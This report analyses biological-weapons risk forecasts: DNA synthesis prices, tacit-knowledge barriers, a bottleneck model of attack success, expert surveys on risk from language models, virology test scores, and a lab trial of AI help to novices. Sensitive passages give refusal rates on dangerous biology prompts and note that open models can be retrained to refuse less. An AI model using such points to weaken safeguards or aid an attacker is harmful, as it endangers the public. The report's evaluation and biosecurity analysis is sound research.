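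Threat assessments focused most on gene synthesis, which is making pieces of DNA long enough to hold a gene. In Carlson's table, the price per base (the unit of DNA's code) fell much faster in some years than in others.

| Period | Price per base of gene synthesis | Average time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2007 | $25 to $0.50 | 17 months |
| 2007 to 2014 | $0.50 to $0.15 | 4 years |
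| 2014 to 2017 | $0.15 to $0.02 | 1 year |

Extending the trend of the first eight years gives far too low a price for 2026. If the price had kept halving every 17 months after 2007, a base would cost about $0.00005 in 2026. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, from the vendors' own pages* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $0.11 across four vendors, over 2,000 times as much.

Someone who expected the slow years to last would have been wrong too. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, wrote that the price had more or less stagnated around $0.30 since 2008, and cited reasons why investment might not lower it much further. In Carlson's table, the price was half that in the year they wrote, and it fell more than sevenfold over the next three years.

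The advertised price in 2026 is higher than Carlson's $0.02 for 2017, but DNA has not necessarily become more expensive. Carlson relies on price surveys and interviews, whereas BioBricks counts only published list prices, and products differ in length and accuracy. Some list prices are still falling. Elegen (2026), a manufacturer, advertised DNA from $0.07 a base pair in January 2026, compared with $0.15 in its March 2025 announcement.

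In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, Carlson (2025) had trouble finding a reliable price for the newest kind of short DNA strands, which companies can now assemble into genes. The prices he had heard ranged from $0.00001 to $0.001 a base. He also noted that no manufacturer had released a new synthesis instrument, or relevant performance figures, since 2008.

Sequencing prices fell much further, from $25 a base in 1990 to about three millionths of a dollar in 2010. Carlson's figures then stay flat from 2012 to 2014 and drop a thousandfold in 2015, which is probably an error or a change in what he was counting. Carlson (2014), in *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, called the story mixed, partly because useful data were getting harder to find. He advises everyone to use the US genome institute's sequencing data instead of his, as he does himself.

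Carlson has warned against treating the curves as a law, writing that "there is no technological determinism here". DNA companies have often charged less than their costs and then gone bankrupt, so prices could rise if the survivors stop losing money or face less competition. He also doubts the common comparison with computer chips. Each new generation of chips needed more transistors, so demand for better chips drove production. But a customer who has finished designing a DNA sequence needs only one copy to make billions of products, which makes it hard for synthesis companies to earn more as they improve.

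### From prices to threats

Carlson did connect his data to danger. His 2003 paper appeared in a biosecurity journal, and Jefferson and colleagues quote him as expecting that home laboratories would appear before long and that a "proliferation of skills" was "inevitable". But his data covered only prices and the output of machines, not skills.

Officials went further. Tara O'Toole, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate in 2011 that methods of altering and synthesising pathogens would "inexorably become simpler and more available across the globe". China's delegation to a review of the Biological Weapons Convention said some individuals could already make deadly viruses. The National Academies' *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011), a scientific review for the same treaty, took the pace and diffusion of technology as two of its three main themes.

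Carlson's curves are evidence only about what buyers would pay, not about whether new buyers could make something dangerous or would want to.

Price charts on a logarithmic scale can also exaggerate how much recent falls in DNA prices matter to a buyer, because every halving looks equally large. Suppose a research project needed $1 million of DNA at 1999 prices and $500,000 for staff and equipment. By 2007 the DNA would have cost $20,000, and the whole project about a third of its 1999 cost. Even free DNA would then have cut the remaining cost by only about 4%.

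### A growing number of capable people

The strongest case for the trend includes skill as well as price. In *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (2019), researchers at Gryphon Scientific studied how long new techniques take to become "democratized", meaning that people with fairly little skill or money can use them successfully. They concluded that the process is speeding up and could take less than three and a half years by the end of the 2020s.

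Techniques spread because suppliers make reagents and equipment cheaper, companies offer a technique as a service once enough laboratories want it, and published methods remain available. More people become able to do a given task and hardly anyone loses the ability, so the number of malicious people among them grows even if their share stays tiny. However, much of this progress depends on demand from legitimate users, so a step that few laboratories need may not get easier at the same rate.

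Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to gain access in the near future (Esvelt, 2021). In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) wrote that current trends suggested tens of thousands of skilled individuals would have access within a decade to the information they needed to cause new pandemics on their own.

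Cheaper DNA can't by itself take the number from zero to thousands, and Esvelt doesn't claim it can. In Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he said that nobody yet knew of a virus that would cause a new pandemic if released, and he described the danger as arising "if and when" people learned to build such things. On this account, many people already have the means but lack the knowledge. His forecast therefore depends on whether scientists make the necessary discoveries by 2032 and publish them. This is why he could also tell Congress that the spread could be delayed or prevented.

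It will be hard to say whether Esvelt was right even when the decade is over, because nobody can count the people who have an ability they have never used. Estimates also depend on how the ability is defined. Righetti's 89,000 people only had to be able to cause an epidemic that kills 10,000, while Esvelt's count of people who could cause a pandemic was zero.

There is some evidence that a larger pool of capable people doesn't produce many attackers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. More people have advanced expertise than 25 years ago, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

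This shows that few skilled people want to attack, but 25 years without a deadlier attack is weak evidence that the growth of the pool is harmless. Even if that growth had doubled the rate of such attacks, from one every 50 years to one every 25, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in 25 years.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Jefferson and colleagues argue that discussions of cheap DNA concentrate on materials and information and overlook tacit knowledge. Laboratory workers learn some of this knowledge through trial and error or from a teacher. Some is spread across a team whose members each understand part of the work, so no single person could pass it on.

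Part of their evidence comes from beginners. One student in a synthetic biology competition planned to work in the laboratory but gave up after a few weeks because there was too little time to learn the basics. A researcher who followed two other teams found that standard DNA parts often didn't work reliably, and that results from one laboratory might not be reproducible in another. Members of an amateur group in Manchester said they had needed weeks to learn to use a pipette properly. A few weeks wouldn't stop a determined person, so the barrier must be the number of such skills and the difficulty of the harder ones.

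Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientific knowledge spreads, found that even experts depend on tacit knowledge. She interviewed the researchers who had synthesised a virus in 2002 using published sequence data. One of the hardest steps required craft-like techniques, and the published protocols did not show how hard it was. Far fewer people could therefore repeat the experiment than could buy the materials and read the paper.

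Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied state weapons programmes, which had money, materials and trained scientists. She found that success also depended on how programmes organised and managed their work, and that secrecy made it harder for knowledge to spread among their staff. According to her later book of the same title, the Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over sixty years and turned several known agents into weapons, but its work on engineered pathogens didn't get beyond an exploratory phase. South Africa spent more than $30 million over twelve years but produced only poisons for assassinations.

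*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that a militarily useful weapon takes more than money, recipes and equipment. Aum Shinrikyo's bioweapons programme fits the same pattern, since it failed even though the cult owned a DNA synthesiser.

These cases are strong evidence that access to materials doesn't guarantee success, but weaker evidence about the present, because the large state programmes ended decades ago and tools have changed. Most of the programmes were also meant to produce weapons that armed forces could store and deliver, so their difficulties don't all apply to Esvelt's threat model, which is about individuals and pandemics.

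Esvelt's forecast is about "skilled individuals", so he agrees that skill matters. He seems to assume that tens of thousands of people will get enough of it from ordinary scientific work. But according to George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley holds that even a comprehensive understanding of civilian biology doesn't easily translate into weapons expertise. We can't tell from the price of DNA which of them is right.

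The most famous demonstration of what purchased DNA makes possible became news in 2017. A Canadian team had re-created horsepox, an extinct virus that is harmless to people, for about $100,000 plus labour, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*. People worried about the trend saw the low cost as a warning. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) adds that the team's reliance on commercial DNA points to a key bottleneck, because most groups that could assemble the pieces couldn't make them.

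Those who stress skill note that the team's leader, David Evans, was a professor of medical microbiology. He told reporters that the work "isn't trivially easy", according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists have recreated an extinct poxvirus in the lab*. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits who could misuse them.

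Both sides would have expected an expert team with that much money to succeed, so its success is hardly evidence for either. How well people without such training perform would be more informative, and the randomised trial of laboratory novices was designed to measure this.

### The bottleneck model

A simple model has room for both arguments. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if someone obtains the materials, finds adequate instructions and carries out the skilled work. For illustration, let the chances be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product:

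$$P = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.0025 = 0.25\%$$

Skilled work is the bottleneck here. Making a step certain to succeed divides the overall chance of success by that step's current chance. Perfecting the materials step, which has a 50% chance, would therefore only double the overall chance, while perfecting the skilled work, which has a 1% chance, would multiply it by 100.

| Situation | Materials | Instructions | Skilled work | Success per attempt | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
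|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25% | 277 |
| Perfect materials and instructions | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 69 |
| Better skilled work only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 5 or 6 |
| All of these improvements | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |

A forecaster who uses the price of DNA as a proxy for risk will be alarmed too early, because the price can keep falling after obtaining the materials has stopped being the main obstacle. Between 1999 and 2007, the price fell fiftyfold. But in this model, no fall in price could have more than doubled the chance of success, because the chance of obtaining the materials can't go above 1.

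Falling DNA prices can matter even if years pass without an attack. Ten attempts have a 97.5% chance of all failing at the starting point and a 90% chance once materials and instructions are perfect, a difference observers would hardly notice. If the skilled work then becomes easier, the chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 50%. Without the earlier improvements, it would have risen only from 0.25% to 12.5%. Cheap materials and good instructions therefore add little danger while skilled work is the bottleneck, but they make each attempt four times as likely to succeed once that work becomes easier.

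The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore reassuring only while tacit knowledge remains necessary, and synthetic biologists are trying to make it less so. Jefferson and colleagues quote two political scientists who in 2009 called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and reply that standard parts haven't enabled members of the public to build aircraft. Engineering reduces the need for craft skill in some parts of a job but still requires specialists, teamwork and expensive equipment, and can create a need for new skills.

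Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, Teran says in *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security* that automated platforms and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are already removing the need for years of hands-on training. She thinks they may allow fully automated research directed by AI within a decade. Ouagrham-Gormley counters that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve. They disagree about whether expertise will remain the bottleneck, so evidence on how much training people still need would be far more useful than another decade of price data.

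### Linked steps and repeated attempts

Multiplying the three chances gives the right answer only if each is the chance of passing a step among people who passed the earlier ones. Using averages over everyone who tries can give the wrong answer, because people who are good at one step are often good at the others.

Suppose 2% of those who try are experts. They always manage the materials and instructions, and they succeed at the skilled work half the time. The other 98% manage each of the first two steps slightly less than half the time and never succeed at the skilled work. The averages across the group are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, so multiplying them gives 0.25%. But the chance that a randomly chosen attempt succeeds is 2% × 50%, or 1%.

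In this example, assuming independence understates the present risk by a factor of four and overstates the danger of cheap inputs. If everyone had perfect materials and instructions, the true risk would still be 1%, because the experts already had them and nobody else could do the skilled work.

The steps can also depend on each other in other ways. Someone who spends less on DNA has more money to spend on equipment or training, so a lower price can slightly improve the chances at a harder step. A new tool might also improve several steps at once, and separate trendlines for each step would not show how much the overall chance of success had changed.

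The best reason to worry about cheap inputs while the bottleneck still holds is that they make repeated attempts easier to afford. If skilled work fails 99 times in 100 purely through bad luck, 69 tries give an even chance of at least one success. The chance that the whole project succeeds then rises from 0.25% to 12.5%, with no improvement in skill.

But if the 1% means that only one person in 100 has the necessary skill, the other 99 will keep failing however often they try. Real projects are somewhere in between, because people can learn from failure if they can work out what went wrong. That is much harder without an experienced colleague to ask, so a secret project may gain less from repetition than an ordinary laboratory.

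Repeated tries also take time and risk discovery. At one try a month, 69 tries would take almost six years. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, each failed try carries a 2% chance of arrest, and the person continues until they succeed or are arrested. They would succeed only about a third of the time, even with unlimited money.

### How screening changes the trend

DNA companies can check orders against databases of dangerous sequences before filling them. The 2018 article that discusses horsepox argues that adequate screening of all synthesised DNA "could eliminate the most serious foreseeable hazards" of misuse by non-state groups. In the bottleneck model, screening lowers the chance of obtaining the materials. If it cuts that chance from 1 to 0.05, the overall chance of success falls twentyfold, whatever the chances at the other steps.

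The price of DNA is what a customer pays when a synthesis company accepts the order. As screening improves, that price becomes a worse proxy for how easily an attacker could get the same material. Carlson's curve could therefore keep falling for legitimate customers while the risk also fell.

Screening can also limit repeated attempts. Evans said that even a highly credentialed researcher couldn't obtain smallpox genes, and would "probably get a call from the FBI" for trying. If a refused order leads to an investigation, an attacker can't count on being free to try again.

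A single improvement in screening lowers the hazard but doesn't stop other trends from raising it again. In the hypothetical world where the hazard doubles every two years, if better screening cut it by 90% and the doubling continued, the hazard would return to its old level in about 6.6 years. To keep it at the lower level, defenders would have to halve the remaining risk every two years.

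## The 2025 expert survey on language models and epidemics

In the Forecasting Research Institute survey behind the 0.3% baseline, published in July 2025, experts estimated how much the risk of a large epidemic would change if large language models gained each of several biological abilities. Their answers estimate how much a change in this proxy alters the hazard rate, which price charts for DNA don't show. Within months of the survey, AI systems had demonstrated at least one of the listed abilities.

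### Who answered and what they forecast

The participants were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The institute found its experts among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. This is a much firmer basis than the seven biorisk experts who finished the 2022 tournament, although people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than most biologists.

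All participants estimated the baseline risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimated the risk again under 13 hypothetical scenarios about what language models could do. The institute's chart of six of these scenarios assumes that AI achieved each result in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The superforecasters' results were much the same.

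Forecasts with a median of 0.3% can differ enormously. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked 77 forecasters a slightly broader question about 2028, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. A fivefold increase is modest compared with that 200-fold range. Forecasters may still agree more about the increase than about the level of risk, since someone who starts at 0.005% can also think that a certain AI capability would multiply the risk by five.

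The increases for different scenarios can't be multiplied together. An AI system that matches expert virologists on one test would probably do well on others too, so the fivefold increases for two different results would mostly overlap.

### A score that came five years early

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates the biological abilities of AI models. It has 322 questions, many with images, and each asks the model to select all the correct statements from a list. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a newer version of the test, explains that each list has four to ten statements and that an answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

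This strict marking makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose each question has six statements. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all six right on 53% of questions (0.9⁶). A person who is correct 77% of the time will do so on only 21%. The best models and human virologists score close to 53% and 21% respectively, so a model with two and a half times the experts' score may be only moderately better at judging each statement.

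Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched it. They thought AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress. But part of the error in 2025 may have come from not knowing what existing models could do, which is easier to fix than bad judgment about the future. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a tracker of scores on the test, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Someone who knew o1's score would have had little reason to expect the next nine percentage points to take more than five years.

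| Model | Date | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

The first three scores are from TakeoverBench and the last two are from SecureBio, which reported the latest score in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen only one earlier model do that, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

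Scores rose more slowly after o3. They gained nine points between o1 and o3, in a little over four months, and then about ten points in the next fourteen months. Extrapolating the earlier pace would have overestimated the best score in June 2026, putting it above 70%. Some slowing is natural on a scale that ends at 100%. We can't tell from the scores whether the models' usefulness to an attacker also grew more slowly, because models can improve at things the test leaves out.

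In July 2026, SecureBio released a revised version with 279 questions, 107 of which have no images. Reflection AI gave those 107 to 13 open models, which anyone can download and run and no developer can withdraw. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and at least five others passed 50%. Human experts scored 21.1%, so open models now far outscore experts on this kind of question. The 56.4% doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two models answered different sets of questions.

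### Whether 0.3% and 1.5% fit together

A baseline forecast is an average over the ways the future might go. Let c be the chance that a condition comes true, and r the risk of an epidemic if it doesn't. Someone who gives the two medians as their own answers is committed to

$$0.3\% = c \times 1.5\% + (1-c) \times r$$

Because r can't be negative, c can't exceed 0.3/1.5, or 20%. It reaches 20% only if r is zero, which would mean that nobody could cause a large epidemic unless AI had done well on this test. If r is 0.2%, c is about 8%.

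Someone who expected the result after 2030 could reasonably give a low value for c, the chance of getting it by early 2026. The two medians are therefore coherent, but only because 0.3% includes the belief that AI probably wouldn't reach this score so soon. That belief was already wrong when the institute published the study, so a person who gave both answers and stands by the second can't keep using 0.3% as their estimate for 2028.

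The group's medians don't have to satisfy the equation, even if every member of the group does. Three invented forecasters show why:

| Forecaster | Chance that the condition comes true | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| B | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| C | 5% | 3% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Each of the three people's forecasts is coherent, but the medians are not, because the median in each column can belong to a different person. A 50% chance of a 1.5% risk alone adds 0.75 percentage points to the baseline, more than twice the median baseline.

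Using means wouldn't solve this. The three forecasters' mean chance of the condition is 35%, and their mean risk if it comes true is 1.63%. The product is 0.57%, which is higher than their mean baseline of 0.43%. The calculation goes wrong because C, who gives the highest conditional risk, also thinks the condition is unlikely. The check is fair only for one person's answers at a time. If many individuals failed it, that would be a good reason to suspect they had answered the hypothetical questions without much thought.

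### Should a reader now adopt 1.5%?

Once the condition is true, the risk would be 1.5% if the test score were the only thing we had learned since the survey, and if the score meant what the forecasters thought it would mean when they answered.

A condition can raise a forecast because it causes the risk, as when a tool makes an attack easier to carry out, or because it signals something else that raises the risk. It is a cause if changing it alone would change the risk. A model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test is a signal, because a developer could raise the score by training the model on the answers, which wouldn't help an attacker. The help a model gives someone in practice could cause harm, but Reflection AI notes that the test doesn't measure successful laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance. The condition in Righetti's model is much closer to a cause,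 since it raises the share of science undergraduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points.

The survey's participants may have been responding partly to signals. In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to complete a specified laboratory task, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for a high score on a written test. If a high score matters because it suggests that AI can help people do such work, then evidence that AI has already helped them do it should be at least as alarming. The gap is small enough to be noise in the medians, and the test covers more than one task, but the participants still seem to have read a great deal into the score.

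The respondents may have imagined AI advancing quickly in every area. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts put the risk of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. A forecaster who reasoned this way would have raised the 2028 estimate after learning of the early score, even if the ability to answer virology questions were harmless in itself.

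For a rough idea of how much this matters, suppose the risk is 2% a year if AI gives attackers substantial practical help and 0.2% if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks that matching the top team would show a 72% chance of such help gets

$$0.72 \times 2\% + 0.28 \times 0.2\% \approx 1.5\%$$

If the forecaster later learns that models can match the team without being much use in a laboratory, and lowers the 72% to 20%, the risk falls to about 0.6% even though the condition is still true.

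The score may mean something different because AI reached it early. Someone who expected AI to match the virologists in the 2030s presumably thought the test was hard, and that any system able to pass it could also do many other things. o3's pass in 2025 could mean either that AI had become dangerous sooner than expected or that the test required less ability than people had assumed. The second interpretation is more natural if the other abilities didn't arrive at the same time, and it makes the score a weaker sign of danger.

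However, the result's early arrival doesn't justify dismissing the 1.5% figure altogether, because the scenario already specified an early date. Participants who expected the result after 2030 had to suppose that it came by the first quarter of 2026, so they could consider what such a surprise would mean. The actual date was only about a year earlier than the scenario's.

Later forecasts show little sign of a move to 1.5%. The institute asked forecasters its broader question several months after o3's result, and their median answer was 0.3%. They were a different group and may not have known about the test, so their answer doesn't prove that informed people had rejected the higher figure. But if a passed test had raised expert estimates fivefold, later forecasts would probably show some increase.

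A reader who trusts the original panel should put the risk above 0.3%, since that figure assumed slower AI progress, but has good reason to keep it below 1.5%. How far above 0.3% to go depends mostly on whether AI helps people do laboratory work, which can't be determined from the score. The later scores don't justify going beyond 1.5% either, because the scenario was about matching the best team, and the experts gave no risk estimate for a rise from 44% to 54%.

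### Forecasts with safeguards in place

The experts also forecast the risk if governments and companies responded. This scenario kept the assumption behind the 1.25% forecast, that AI had enabled half of non-experts to complete the laboratory task, and added two kinds of protection. AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and make their safeguards harder to get around, and major economies would require DNA companies to screen customers as well as orders. With both in place, the median expert's forecast fell to 0.4%.

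The measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added, or nearly nine-tenths, and cut the total risk by about two-thirds. Neither measure would do much about an accident in a laboratory that already has a pathogen, so the experts may have thought the measures would work better against deliberate attacks than the totals suggest.

These forecasts also mix the effect of screening laws with what such laws would indicate about governments. If several major economies had passed them, their governments would probably also be taking epidemics seriously and cooperating, and both would lower the risk even without screening. If the experts assumed this, some of the fall to 0.4% is due to the governments' general competence. A country that passed the same law while everything else stayed the same might reduce its risk by less.

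The combination of protections doesn't match present conditions, either. Open models now score above 50% on the text questions of the virology test, so the most capable systems available to the public are not all proprietary. Refusal rates vary widely. On a SecureBio benchmark of whether models decline dangerous biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Ten of the 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison refused at most 35.9%. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also retrain it to refuse less. Quoting 0.4% as the risk "with safeguards" because some safeguards exist would therefore be a mistake.

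### The survey behind the 12% figure

In 2026, news outlets reported two far higher estimates from a single survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. MIT News summarised an Axios article in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities by 2030. Another Axios article, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

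Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the survey's forecasts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey took place in three rounds in late 2025. Respondents gave ratings and reasons, saw what others had written, and could then revise their answers. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk, including "weapons and cyberattacks". For that category, the average chance they gave of a catastrophic outcome was 21% if organisations and governments added no new protections, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The 12% forecast therefore assumes more action than is being taken now. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

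| | 2025 epidemic study | 2026 AI risk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused epidemic, with or without AI | Harm from the use of AI in cyberattacks or in weapons of any kind |
| Threshold | More than 100,000 deaths | More than a million deaths, *or* more than $100 billion in losses, *or* intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
| Period | The year 2028 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
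| Respondents | 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, 22 superforecasters | 272 AI experts, who rated the risks in their own areas |
| Result | Median of 0.3%, or 1.5% after the test result | Mean of 21%, or 12% with more mitigation |

The thresholds alone could explain most of the difference. The 2026 survey would count a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody as a catastrophe, so the phrase "could kill millions" doesn't describe everything it covers. An epidemic that killed 300,000 people after a laboratory accident, without AI involvement, would count only in the 2025 study.

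The respondents were also different people with different training. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk and governance staff from banks and other large companies, experts from the Korean and British AI safety institutes, and academics. Their shared knowledge of AI may well make them better than biologists at predicting how models will improve, but it helps less in judging whether an attacker could start an epidemic.

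The 2026 figures are also means, so a few very high answers can pull them well above the median. The answer format may have raised them further. Respondents spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and a person with no idea how to divide it could put 20% on each. The average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. Respondents did distinguish between risks, so they weren't all splitting evenly, but even a slight tendency towards an equal split would greatly inflate a small probability. This might also be why the estimated chance of catastrophe with mitigation was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

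At a constant rate, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, some fifteen times the biologists' 0.3%. But the two surveys can't be compared properly without knowing how much of the 21% the AI experts attributed to epidemics, and nobody asked them. If epidemics accounted for a tenth, their forecast would be about 0.4% a year, close to the baseline in the 2025 study. If epidemics accounted for half, it would be about 2.2% a year, higher than even the biologists' forecast for a scenario in which AI matched the virologists.

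## A laboratory trial of novices and what forecasters expected

An AI system's high score on a virology test is alarming only if the system can also help people do the laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this in the summer of 2025 by giving 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with access to AI. On the main measure, the group with AI did no better than the group without it. This surprised most of the 77 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute had asked to predict the result.

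### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These included o3, which had already matched the best team of virologists on the written test. The developers' filters for dangerous biological requests were off.

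Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and low-risk materials but no technical instruction, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a person completed all three "core" tasks, which represent the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three.

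| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 7% | 10% |

The results for separate tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* look better for AI. None of the differences is statistically significant across all 153 participants, though cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one would favour AI this strongly by luck. AI users also finished cell culture about six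 days sooner and in fewer attempts, which strengthens the case for a real effect.

Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through the rest of the task. A statistical model that accounts for this order put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

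More than half of the internet group learned cell culture without AI or a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so people seem to learn some tacit knowledge quite well from video. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory. The trial partly supports their warning, since one beginner in 15 completed the core tasks with only the internet for guidance. However, those beginners had a working laboratory and all the materials, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.

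### What nine successes can rule out

With so few successes, one or two people could have reversed the result. If two more AI users had completed the core tasks, the AI group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The observed risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times as much. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be from 1.6% to 17% under this interval.

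The trial was too small because its planners expected far more people to succeed. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people per group.

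To get more information from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This per-task figure shouldn't be compounded, because three independent gains of 1.42 would multiply to almost threefold, while the same model gave an estimated ratio of only 1.32 for completing the whole core sequence.

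The statistical model gives the best available estimate of uplift, the increase in people's chance of success when they use AI. Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. A modest benefit is likely, and a fivefold one is very unlikely for average beginners using these AI models. A doubling remains possible and would matter to planners.

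### What 77 people predicted

Before anyone knew the outcome, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices in each group would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

The median forecast of 12% success without AI was not far off. If it were correct, five or fewer successes among 76 people would still happen about 9% of the time. The median forecast of 27% with AI was badly wrong, since at that rate the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. But the trial can't exclude the 2.25-fold increase that the two medians imply, because that ratio is inside the interval.

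| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates and virologists were furthest off, with biosecurity experts in between. The virologists' mistake was mainly about beginners, whom they expected to do well with or without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard the work was when they were learning it. The ratio of the virologists' medians was 1.3, which implies the smallest proportional benefit from AI of the three groups and is almost exactly what the later statistical model estimated for the core sequence.

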